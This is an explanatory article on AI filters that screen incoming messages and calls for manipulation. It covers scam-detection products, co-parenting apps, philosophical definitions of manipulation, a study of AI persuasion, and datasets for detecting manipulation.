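# Protective AI filters that decide which human influences a user may receive

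## What a protective filter does

A protective filter is an AI system that screens what other people send to a user in order to protect that user. It scans incoming messages or calls, estimates whether each one is manipulative or harmful, and either adds a note to the suspect ones or removes them. The sender is the person whose message or call is screened. The filter setter is whoever chooses the filter's rules, and may be the user, a parent or guardian, the company that provides the service, or the state.

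A protective filter uses much of the same technology as the spam filters that email companies have run for decades. Spam is mostly bulk mail from strangers, but a protective filter may also screen a private message from someone the user has known for years. Such a message may contain no bad link or forged address and still harm the user through the way the sender tries to influence them. This harm is usually called manipulation. Most writers contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion (giving someone reasons to assess), though they dispute its exact definition. A protective filter also acts for the user's own good, unlike an employer's scan of staff email for leaked secrets, which protects the employer.

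### Four cases

Four invented cases show how much the material varies.

A widower has spent ten weeks writing to a suitor he met online. They have never met in person, and the suitor is now asking him for money to pay a hospital bill.

A woman's sister writes to her almost every day about their ill father. In one message she writes, "He keeps asking where you are, and I've stopped making excuses for you." The sister wants her to visit.

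A man's friend has argued for months that he should convert to the friend's religion. The friend sends books, answers objections and invites him to services.

A mother gets texts from her former spouse that insult her and, two lines later, give the new pick-up time for the children.

The widower's case is the easy one, at least in hindsight, because the suitor is lying. The sister may be telling the truth about their father, and the woman might choose to visit anyway if she thought it over. No single message from the friend looks improper, so anything wrong would have to show up in the pattern of messages. If a filter hides the former spouse's texts, a parent may miss a new pickup time and leave two children waiting at the school gate.

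### One message, step by step

Suppose the suitor writes: "They won't discharge me until I pay. Could you send 2,000 today? Please don't mention it to your son."

A filter first has to intercept the message, and makers do this in different places. Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* describes a feature that analyses notifications from supported chat apps. The feature works from outside those apps, so it gives no alerts while the user has one open. BestInterest, an app for separated parents, gives the user a dedicated phone number for all contact with the other parent. Apple (2025) says iMessages are encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which leaves the phone as the place to screen them.

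The filter then considers context, because it cannot otherwise tell the suitor from a stranded daughter who sends almost the same words. Useful context includes how the conversation began, how long it has run and what the sender has asked for before. This step is unavoidable for romance scams because, as Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains, they rely on gradual manipulation and lack the typical warning signs.

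A model uses the text and the context to compute a score *s*, the estimated probability that the message is manipulative or harmful. In an invented example, the suitor's text alone scores 0.4, but adding the ten weeks of courtship and an earlier request for money raises the score to 0.85. The filter intervenes when *s* is at or above a threshold *t*. There can be several thresholds, such as 0.6 for a warning and 0.95 for moving the message to a separate folder. With these thresholds, the widower sees a warning. Lowering *t* catches more manipulative messages but also flags more harmless ones, such as a message from a daughter.

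Real systems often report one of a few categories instead of the number. Apple's *Meet Trust Insights* introduces a tool in iOS 27 that a banking app, for example, can use to check whether someone may be coaching the user into a payment. The tool returns "unknown", "medium" or "high". Apple tells developers never to treat "unknown" as low risk, because it means only that the system has no evidence either way.

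After a filter intervenes, it may keep a record, allow an appeal, or both. The Pixel feature has a "Not a scam" button, and tapping it also turns detection off in that conversation for a while. This is convenient when the filter is wrong, but the suitor can also ask the widower to tap it. Apple seems to have considered this problem. Users can switch Trust Insights off, but a cooldown period may follow, to protect people whom a scammer has talked into doing so.

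Protective filters differ in whether they keep records. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the company's scam detection for phone calls stores no audio or transcript, on the phone or anywhere else. That protects the widower's privacy, but it also means that his son or his bank would have nothing to examine afterwards. According to *Co-parenting Apps*, a legal information page from the University of East Anglia, co-parenting apps record everything, which is one reason they are useful where one parent has harassed the other.

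### Five degrees of intervention, and who chooses them

Interventions come in five degrees, in rising order of force. Applied to the suitor's message, they look like this:

- Annotate: the message arrives with a piece of information attached, such as the date of the suitor's first message.
- Warn: it arrives with a verdict, such as "Likely scam".
- Delay: it arrives after a wait, or the payment it asks for goes through only after a wait.
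- Quarantine: it goes to a separate folder, where the widower can look if he wants to.
- Block: it never reaches him, and nothing tells him that it existed.

Each of these can apply to a message or to a sender. Message filtering affects a single message, and the suitor can still write again. Contact filtering affects every later message from the suitor too. This looks attractive in the widower's case, but in the mother's it would block the pick-up times along with the insults.

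The filter setter picks the degree, the threshold and the target. Often there are two setters, because the provider chooses the default and the user can keep or change it. Google's scam detection is off by default for calls and on by default for chats. The state is involved less often. The University of East Anglia's page mentions that some local judges order separated parents to use a co-parenting app. These orders cover which channel the parents use, but not yet what a filter may remove from it.

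### Products in use at the end of 2026

Phone calls have the widest range of tools. Google's Scam Detection runs a small AI model on the phone while the user talks, and alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and a notification if the conversation resembles a known scam. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who wants payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. The phone also beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes, so the caller knows the feature is on.

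A stronger tool works without judging content. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling (Liderman, 2026, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*). If the app confirms that it is not, the phone hangs up and can then notify the user.

Apple's call screening leaves the judgement to the user. *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* lists three settings for numbers outside the user's contacts: let them ring, ask the caller for a reason before the phone rings, or send them silently to voicemail. Missed calls from unknown numbers can go to a separate list.

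Google turns on spam protection automatically in its Messages app and tells the user so. The software can hide suspected spam in a folder or block its delivery, and Google can suspend senders who break its terms, which is contact filtering by the provider. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, October 2026) describes an additional, opt-in mode that sends conversations with unknown senders to larger Gemini models in the cloud, which assess the context and the sender's likely intent. Google says that nobody, including Google, can read the data there, but the conversation still leaves the phone, whereas Google's scam detection for calls runs entirely on the device. The ordinary spam protection looks for known spam patterns on the phone, but it uploads links to Google for checking and may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages.

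Co-parenting apps go furthest into personal relationships. BestInterest promises to filter and neutralise emotionally charged messages before the user sees them, and the other parent need not install or agree to anything. Descriptions of what the user receives differ. BestInterest's launch release, *AI for Co-Parents Is Here*, describes the app as keeping only child-focused messages, while Karen Covy's *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace* describes it as removing the charged language from incoming messages. The difference matters to the mother in the fourth case. An app that sorts whole messages has to decide whether one containing both an insult and a pick-up time counts as child-focused, while an app that edits messages can deliver the time without the insult. Editing doesn't fit neatly into any of the five degrees. If she can open the original, the insult is quarantined;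 if she can't, the app has blocked part of the message and delivered the rest in words the sender did not choose.

Parental approval filters contacts rather than the content of their messages. Apple (2025) announced that children must send their parents a request before communicating with a new phone number, and that other companies' apps can adopt the same procedure. Apple (2026) says parents can require this approval in Messages, FaceTime and Phone. On Android, Google's *Set up your child's contacts* describes a setting called "Only contacts I add". Even with this setting on, anyone can leave the child a voicemail, an approved contact can bring an unapproved person into a group call, and WhatsApp is not restricted unless the parent blocks the whole app. A parent who approves a group chat also lets every member call and text the child separately.

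| System | What it reads | Degree | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Detection for calls (Google) | Live speech | Warn | User; off by default |
| Bank-call verification (Liderman) | Caller's number, checked with the bank's app | Block, with a notice | Provider and bank |
| Call screening (Apple) | Caller's number and stated reason | Annotate or quarantine | User |
| Spam protection in Messages (Google) | Message text, links, unknown numbers | Warn, quarantine or block | Provider; user can switch it off |
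| Chat scam warnings (Google) | Notifications from chat apps | Warn | Provider; user can switch it off |
| Enhanced protection in Messages (Pogorelec) | Conversations with unknown senders, unfamiliar links | Warn | User; opt-in |
| Trust Insights (Apple) | The user's behaviour and timing, basic sensor data | Usually warn or delay | App developer; user can switch it off |
| BestInterest (BestInterest) | The other parent's messages | Removes hostile content | User |
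| Approval of new contacts (Apple; Google) | Phone number or contact | Block until approved | Parent |

Trust Insights differs from the rest of this list because it acts on what the user is about to do and never examines the content of messages. It is included because it targets the same influence at a later point. In Apple's example, a user is setting up a large transfer to a family member's supposed doctor, and the app shows a warning and delays the payment. Apple advises against blocking a transaction on this signal alone.

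Most of these products target strangers. Google never runs its call detection on calls with saved contacts, and the cloud mode covers unknown senders. This limit is sensible for privacy but works poorly against romance scams. After ten weeks, the widower may well have saved the suitor's number, which would stop the call detector from running on their calls. The sister and the friend were already in the address book and want no money, so there is no scam to detect.

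General-purpose assistants could fill that gap. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents that keep working across a user's applications and communicate on the user's behalf, and lists Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as early products of this kind. The paper is about delegation rather than protection, but an agent that already handles a user's messages could take an instruction like "keep my sister's guilt trips away from me" without anyone building a product for it.

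### Why demand is growing

Scams alone would explain much of the demand for protective filters. Google says Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That figure counts blocks and alerts, so it includes any honest messages the software flagged by mistake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the misuse of AI for scams and fraud well documented, but add that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. It is also unclear how much the existing filters help. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* cites a Google-commissioned survey in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. People who buy different phones may differ in other ways, so the survey is weak evidence of the filters' effect.

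There is better evidence on a related worry, that AI makes senders more convincing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

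The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems outperformed every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, 43 of the debaters tried again and moved opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI.

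Speed and volume seem to account for the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

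That last result is probably the study's best argument for a filter, because it suggests that people cannot do this screening unaided. But it supports a somewhat different filter from the ones on sale. The AI won by making a large number of claims about public policy. A filter tuned to urgency, secrecy or requests for gift cards would have let most of them through, and catching the false ones would take a fact-checker.

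The fourth experiment is closer to the widower's situation because participants could give away real money. After a chat with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%. However, £1 is far less than a pensioner's savings, and the charity was real.

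The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less to a scammer, who needs the widower's agreement only for as long as a bank transfer takes, but the friend who hopes for a conversion needs a lasting change and would have to keep writing.

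The results are also limited because all the persuaders in the study were strangers to the people they wrote to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. So the results apply most directly to someone like the suitor at the start of the courtship, who could now hand the writing to an AI and court many widowers at once. They are much weaker evidence of what the sister, the friend or the former spouse would gain from the same help.

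## How manipulation differs from persuasion

The sister's message about their father could be a guilt trip or a fair reproach. A filter that screens for manipulation has to treat it as one or the other, so its designers need a definition of manipulation. Philosophers have offered several, but each misclassifies some familiar tactic.

### Two questions

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), separates two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is wrong.

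Defining manipulation as all influence except coercion and rational persuasion has an implausible result if manipulation is also held to be always wrong. Dressing up for a job interview would then be wrong, since good clothes are neither a threat nor an argument.

Most philosophers also leave wrongness out of the definition of manipulation, whereas "murder" means wrongful killing. Allen Wood's reason is that a moral argument should point to facts about the situation, which a word that already implies wrongness cannot supply. Filter designers have a practical reason to leave out wrongness, because they would otherwise have to decide whether a message is wrong before their software could label it manipulative.

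The Stanford Encyclopedia tests definitions of manipulation with an invented example. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, has failed to convince her with reasons, and does not want to force her. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, so a good definition should cover most of them and leave out ordinary argument.

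### Bypassing reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The argument is that rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, so manipulation, as its opposite, presumably works around it. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would be a perfect example, since a hidden "Drink Coke" would make viewers buy a drink without any thought.

Irving's tactics don't work this way, since Tonya notices the nagging, thinks about it and gives in. A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. It would include showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does, and asking someone to imagine being treated the way they treat others.

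Gorin (2014) gives another argument against the idea in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* He imagines Jones, a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. Jones wants these voters to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him. He would not bother quoting Scripture if he thought they couldn't make that inference, so he manipulates them through their own reasoning.

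Gorin offers a second case in response to a defender who might say that Jones still subverts the voters' reasoning because he misleads them. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. You had good reasons to trust him, and they led you to true beliefs. If you later read about the plot in his journal, you could still reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care only whether a reason works, so they will use good reasons when those work best.

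The suitor may have spent his first nine weeks in much the same way. If he gave the widower good advice about his garden and his blood pressure, a filter could have read every message and found nothing wrong.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that the manipulator does this by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person makes decisions.

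The best argument for this account compares manipulation with coercion and persuasion. A robber needs the victim to see the gun, and someone making an argument needs the listener to follow it, but manipulators often fail once the target finds out. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago's plot to make Othello jealous of his wife depends on Othello not knowing about it. The account also explains why manipulation might threaten autonomy, since people cannot reflect on an influence that they do not notice. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) disputes this link, arguing that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous and that only empirical tests can show whether a given technology reduces autonomy.

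But much manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) points out that people can recognise a guilt trip, feel guilty anyway and act on the guilt. Some writers therefore say that manipulators hide their intention rather than their influence, but the teenager's intention is also obvious.

Jongepier and Klenk mention another way to save the definition, which is to classify open pressure as coercion. But then the sister would be coercing the woman with one sentence about their father, which would put her in the same category as the robber.

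### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes beliefs, desires and emotions as three levers inside a person. Each lever has an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation.
- Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

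Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. This covers lies, temptation, and some tactics that involve no falsehood. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will give his wish for Chinese food more weight than it deserves. She already knew what he wanted, so he has not deceived her.

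On Noggle's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals for belief and emotion. He draws an analogy with lying, since a person lies by asserting what they think is false, even if it turns out to be true. He accepts the awkward consequence that a racist who sincerely believes racial fear is appropriate does not manipulate people by stirring it up, though the racist may be doing something worse. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, which requires the belief or emotion to actually be faulty.

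An advantage of the trickery account is that it can judge the same technique differently depending on the speaker's intent. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is counselling the listener. Using equally vivid images to stir up anger that the speaker thinks is baseless is manipulation. Noggle concludes that manipulation can't be defined by a list of inherently manipulative techniques. This is a problem for filter designers, because a list of techniques is the easiest thing to build.

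He also acknowledged that his definition is hard to apply. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his words to have. Usually only people close to Smith could know all this.

### Pressure

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a person can manipulate without trickery. In one example, Mark, a horrible cook, threatens to hurt himself unless his wife Carola eats the lunch he made. This is plainly emotional blackmail, but it is hard to say how Mark has distorted Carola's thinking. She need not believe anything false, and if she takes the threat seriously, eating the lunch is a sensible response.

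One view is that manipulation is a kind of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is intimidated and agrees, hoping for a better relationship with the doctor. The doctor has neither convinced the patient nor made refusal overwhelmingly difficult. On this view, manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

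The pressure account covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, tactics that are hard to explain under the hidden-influence and trickery accounts. But it does not cover pure misdirection. When Iago plants a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it, he puts no pressure on Othello. Most supporters of the account therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

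Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure fits the examples well, but it doesn't explain why one word should cover two such different things. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to connect them through the idea of a mistake. On this account, trickery leads people into faulty states of mind, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether the claim about pressure is convincing. Carola is a difficult case for that claim, because she may well judge it best to eat the lunch.

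### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk would rather look at what manipulators fail to care about than at what they intend. Persuaders choose a method because it helps the other person see reasons. Manipulators choose a method because it gets results. He turns this into two conditions that non-manipulative influence must meet:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
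2. The method does in fact reveal reasons to the person.

Influence that fails either condition is manipulative. Mark fails the first, because he would have said anything that got the lunch eaten. A politician who gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it also fails the first. Klenk adds the example of a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will choose the healthy dishes. The manager wants what is good for them but does not care whether they see why it is good. On this account, manipulation can also be unplanned, as when people sulk because they badly want something and have not thought about how they are trying to get it.

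Klenk's account allows some emotional influence. A picture or a display of feeling can also reveal reasons, as long as it helps the person recognise and respond to them.

This makes the definition very broad. Many parents of small children and many lovers would count as manipulators. Klenk accepts this and holds that whether manipulation is wrong depends on the context. Read literally, his second condition also covers a person who makes an honest but poor attempt to explain something, which can't be what most people mean by manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk themselves worry that the account may be too far from how people ordinarily use the word. They also ask whether it should apply in settings where nobody owes anyone this kind of care.

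### Choices a person would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, looks at the effect on the listener and ignores the speaker's mind. He does this because he is writing about statements produced by AI systems, and it is controversial whether these systems have intentions.

His test depends on what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a choice if she

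1. has been presented with all the available information relevant to it, and
2. has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

Tarsney keeps these conditions modest so that researchers could actually put people in them, or come close, and see what they decide. He does not assume that a person in these conditions reasons well or draws the right conclusions.

A statement is manipulative, with respect to a choice, if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In the simplest version, we compare the option the statement tends to make her choose with the option she would choose if the speaker did nothing. The statement is manipulative if, from the semi-ideal position, she would regard the first option as worse in her actual circumstances. For example, the widower would keep his 2,000 if the suitor sent no message,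 but the message leads him to send the money. If he knew everything about the suitor and had a week to think, he would surely prefer to keep the money, so the message is manipulative.

The test is attractive for a protective filter because it works whether the influence is open or hidden and does not require a theory of what is good for the widower. Tarsney chose it partly to keep developers from imposing their values, but philosophers dispute how much idealised deliberation can settle.

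But the test fits human senders less well than AI systems. Tarsney proposes it as a stricter standard than people ordinarily apply to one another, and an honest mistake can be manipulative under it. Suppose the sister misunderstands a doctor and writes that their father has only days to live. The woman misses a job interview to see him, which she wouldn't have done if she had known the truth. The sister has manipulated her under this test.

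Tarsney's use of "available" is also a problem, because it means information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. That works for a claim about vaccines but not for the question of whether an old man has been asking for his daughter, which perhaps three people can answer. A filter designer would have to extend "available" to include what the people involved know, and then find some way of getting that information from them.

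The test also misses some cases of manipulation. In Gorin's story of the lie that never comes, the sound advice leads the listener towards choices he would endorse on reflection, so every message passes.

Tarsney does not expect anyone to apply the test by hand, which he estimates would take at least thousands of hours for a single AI model. He suggests automated "defensive systems" that attach relevant context to misleading statements. In a protective filter, this would mean annotating those statements.

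### The accounts as filter rules

Each account can serve as a rule for flagging messages. The table applies six rules to the four cases, assuming the filter somehow has all the facts it needs.

| Flag the message if… | Suitor | Sister | Friend | Former spouse | What the filter must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it bypasses the user's reasoning | No | No | No | No | How the user's mind processes the message |
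| the user cannot easily notice the influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No | Only if the friendship is a front | No | What the user is aware of |
| the sender aims to cause a belief, desire or emotion that the sender considers faulty (Noggle) | Yes | Only if she thinks the guilt is undeserved | Only if he doubts his own arguments | Only if the insults are insincere | The sender's beliefs and aims |
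| it makes refusal costly without forcing the user | Yes | Yes | Only if the friendship depends on converting | Only if the insults back up a demand | The relationship, and what the sender wants |
| the sender does not care whether it reveals reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Only if she would write whatever worked | Only if he would say whatever worked | Only if the insults back up a demand | What the sender would otherwise have written |
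| it moves the user away from a choice the user would endorse (Tarsney) | Yes | Only if the woman would decide to stay away | Only if the man would decide not to convert | Only if the insults push the mother into such a choice | The facts, and the user's considered choice |

Five of the six rules flag the suitor, so the makers of scam filters probably do not need to settle the philosophical dispute. The exception is the rule about bypassing reason, which flags nobody because even the suitor offers a reason, although a false one. A looser version of that rule, covering any non-rational influence, would flag the suitor, the sister and the former spouse, and perhaps the friend when he is especially warm.

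The choice of rule makes the most difference for the sister. Her case is a clear "no" under the hidden-influence rule and a clear "yes" under the pressure rule, and under the other three it depends on facts about her or the woman. The friend mostly passes if he is sincere. The former spouse's insults are cruel, but they are hardly an attempt to influence the mother's choices unless they are meant to support some demand.

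The last column is the main difficulty for software. The suitor's text contains a deadline and a request for secrecy, which are decent signs of pressure and perhaps of something to hide, but it doesn't show whether he is in hospital. The sister's sentence contains a reproach, but it doesn't show whether the reproach is true, whether she believes it is fair, or how the woman would feel about the visit a year later. Earlier messages can help with some of this, especially the relationship. Still, software can't apply any of the rules from the text alone, and how well it can guess the rest is an empirical question.

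Some manipulation is even harder to see in the text. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes changing someone's mind from changing their situation. He borrows the example of Smith, who climbs a water tower and makes a scene after a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit him. The police talk him down, take him back to the clinic and suggest that it keep him overnight, which leaves the admitting officer little choice. A former spouse could do something similar by moving the pick-up time to the middle of the mother's shift, so that she has to ask for a favour. An app that removed insults and kept practical details would pass on the new time as a practical detail.

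In a 2025 book described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen argues instead that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. Cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, depending on how many features they share with them, such as exploiting a psychological weakness, lacking transparency, or departing from what people would expect in the situation. This suits a filter that produces a score, since a model can weigh many features at once. It also means that there is no natural boundary for the threshold to match, so whoever sets the threshold decides where manipulation begins.

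Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the specific feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. A filter could do this by telling the widower, "This person is asking you to keep a payment secret from your family." He can check that against the message without any theory of manipulation.

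### Guilt that fits the facts

Guilt trips appear on nearly every list of manipulative tactics, but people sometimes have good reason to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her when he makes her feel guilty about it. The sister's case is harder because staying away from an ill parent is not always wrong.

Consider her message again: "He keeps asking where you are, and I've stopped making excuses for you." Three different histories could lie behind it.

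Suppose the woman promised to visit their father every month but has not come since March, and he really does ask for her. The guilt fits the situation, so on Noggle's account the sister is counselling her, like the person who describes the starving children. Tarsney's test would probably give the same result, because a woman who thought it over might well decide to keep her promise. On the pressure account, the message is still manipulative, because deserved guilt is as unpleasant as undeserved guilt. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether the sister chose the sentence to remind the woman of her promise or just because it would hurt.

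Now suppose that their father hit the woman throughout her childhood and that the sister knows it. Most people would say that the woman owes him no visits and that the reproach is unfair. Yet if the sister sincerely thinks that daughters must forgive dying fathers, she is not manipulating the woman on Noggle's account, though she is mistaken and perhaps cruel. An objective standard would count the reproach as manipulative, which is the more natural answer, but the filter would then have to be built with a view on what abused children owe their parents.

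In the last version, their father has not asked for anyone, and the sister says he has in order to produce guilt. Nearly every account would count this lie as manipulation.

Noggle's account seems right about the broken promise. Guilt is one way people notice that they have let someone down. A filter that hid the message would keep a true and relevant fact from the woman as she decides, which is close to what manipulators do. The pressure account is wrong here because it measures only how uncomfortable it is to refuse, even though some refusals should be uncomfortable.

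Deserved guilt can still be excessive. On Noggle's account, emotions should make facts stand out only as much as those facts matter. In another of his examples, while Jack and Jill discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, to make her anxious and easier to bully. The layoffs are a real possibility but have nothing to do with the holidays. The illness of the woman's father does bear on whether she should visit, but daily reproaches for two months could make her give too little weight to her job and her own children, which also matter. Software can count the reproaches but cannot determine how many would be fair.

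The message is identical in all three versions, so no analysis of its wording can distinguish them. The woman is much better able to tell them apart, because she knows what she promised and what her childhood was like, and she can phone her father to find out whether he has been asking for her.

### Manipulative or harmful

Manipulation and harm are different properties, but a filter with a single score treats them as one. Jongepier and Klenk argue that harm cannot define manipulation. Some manipulation serves its target's interests, and many things that work against those interests, such as coercion, are not manipulation.

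Honest influence can do harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who accepts good arguments for feeding a child a nutritious meal but cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A truthful message can also hurt, as when a friend writes that someone has died.

Manipulation can also do good. In one version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's story, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say he did the right thing, though an honest way would have been better.

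El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of influencing someone from harm in the outcome. On many accounts, manipulation does some harm in the process even when the outcome is good, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy. They admit that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body. A filter that blocked the coach's message would remove the evidence along with the shaming.

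Gorin describes a man, Jacques, who believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence in the hope that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. A sincere atheist who sent Jacques the same arguments, with no idea of what they would do to him, would have caused the same harm without manipulating him.

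For these reasons a filter would do better with separate scores for harm and manipulation. The mother mainly needs the harm score. She can tell the filter which insults hurt, so it doesn't have to infer her former spouse's motives. The widower needs the manipulation score, because until the money is gone, the suitor's messages probably make him happier than anything else in his week. The labels also have different consequences for the sender. Calling the sister's message manipulative accuses her of something, possibly on the basis of one sentence, whereas calling it painful describes its effect on the woman, who can say whether that is right.

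Even when an influence is correctly called manipulation, whether it is wrong remains an open question, because few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Some would say that this is wrong to a degree but that the lives saved outweigh the wrong. Others would say that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in such a case. The practical difference is that on the first view the interrogator still has a moral reason to prefer an honest method if he can find one.

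Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts as manipulation many of the small things people do to smooth over awkwardness or calm someone's insecurities. A filter that used such a broad definition would constantly flag a tactful colleague. Other writers point out that people with little power, such as children and prisoners, often manipulate because they have few other ways to get what they want. An ill father who cannot travel may have few ways to get his daughter to visit besides making her feel guilty.

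The friend's case shows another way to misuse the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire criticized two economists for inferring that certain sales practices were manipulative because they thought the customers' choices were too irrational to have any other explanation. If the man converts, his relatives may likewise treat the conversion itself as proof that the friend manipulated him. Developers who trained a filter on relatives' complaints would build that inference into the software.

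## Whether software can recognise manipulation

Researchers test manipulation detectors on conversations that people have labelled as manipulative or harmless. On the main tests, general-purpose models from 2025 did little better than a program that labels every conversation manipulative. Small models did better after training for the task but still made many mistakes.

### How people label the conversations

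In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built one of the first large datasets for recognising manipulation, using 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Three students read each dialogue and decided whether it contained mental manipulation, defined as using language to influence or control someone's state of mind or perception for the manipulator's benefit. If they said yes, they could also choose from 11 techniques, such as intimidation or playing the victim, and five vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem.

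This definition is broader than most of the philosophical accounts. A shopkeeper who truthfully praises a coat influences the customer's perception for the shopkeeper's own benefit. The students must therefore have relied partly on their own sense of the word, and they often disagreed. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic known as Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected to do so by chance. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The three students reached a kappa of 0.596, and all three gave the same answer on 73% of the dialogues.

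Film characters speak for an audience, so later researchers looked for more natural conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduces a dataset of group conversations from reality shows, which are closer to daily life, though producers edit them for drama. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReaMent, a dataset of 5,000 dialogues, averaging 80 words each, from transcripts of unscripted web videos. Agreement among its three annotators was lower, with a kappa of 0.52, and all three gave the same answer on 67% of the dialogues. Each annotator had already matched at least 85% of the MentalManip labels on a qualifying test.

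In both projects, the labels record what outsiders think of a short excerpt. The annotators could not ask the people in the conversation what they meant, or how they felt about it a year later. A filter reading the sister's message is in much the same position.

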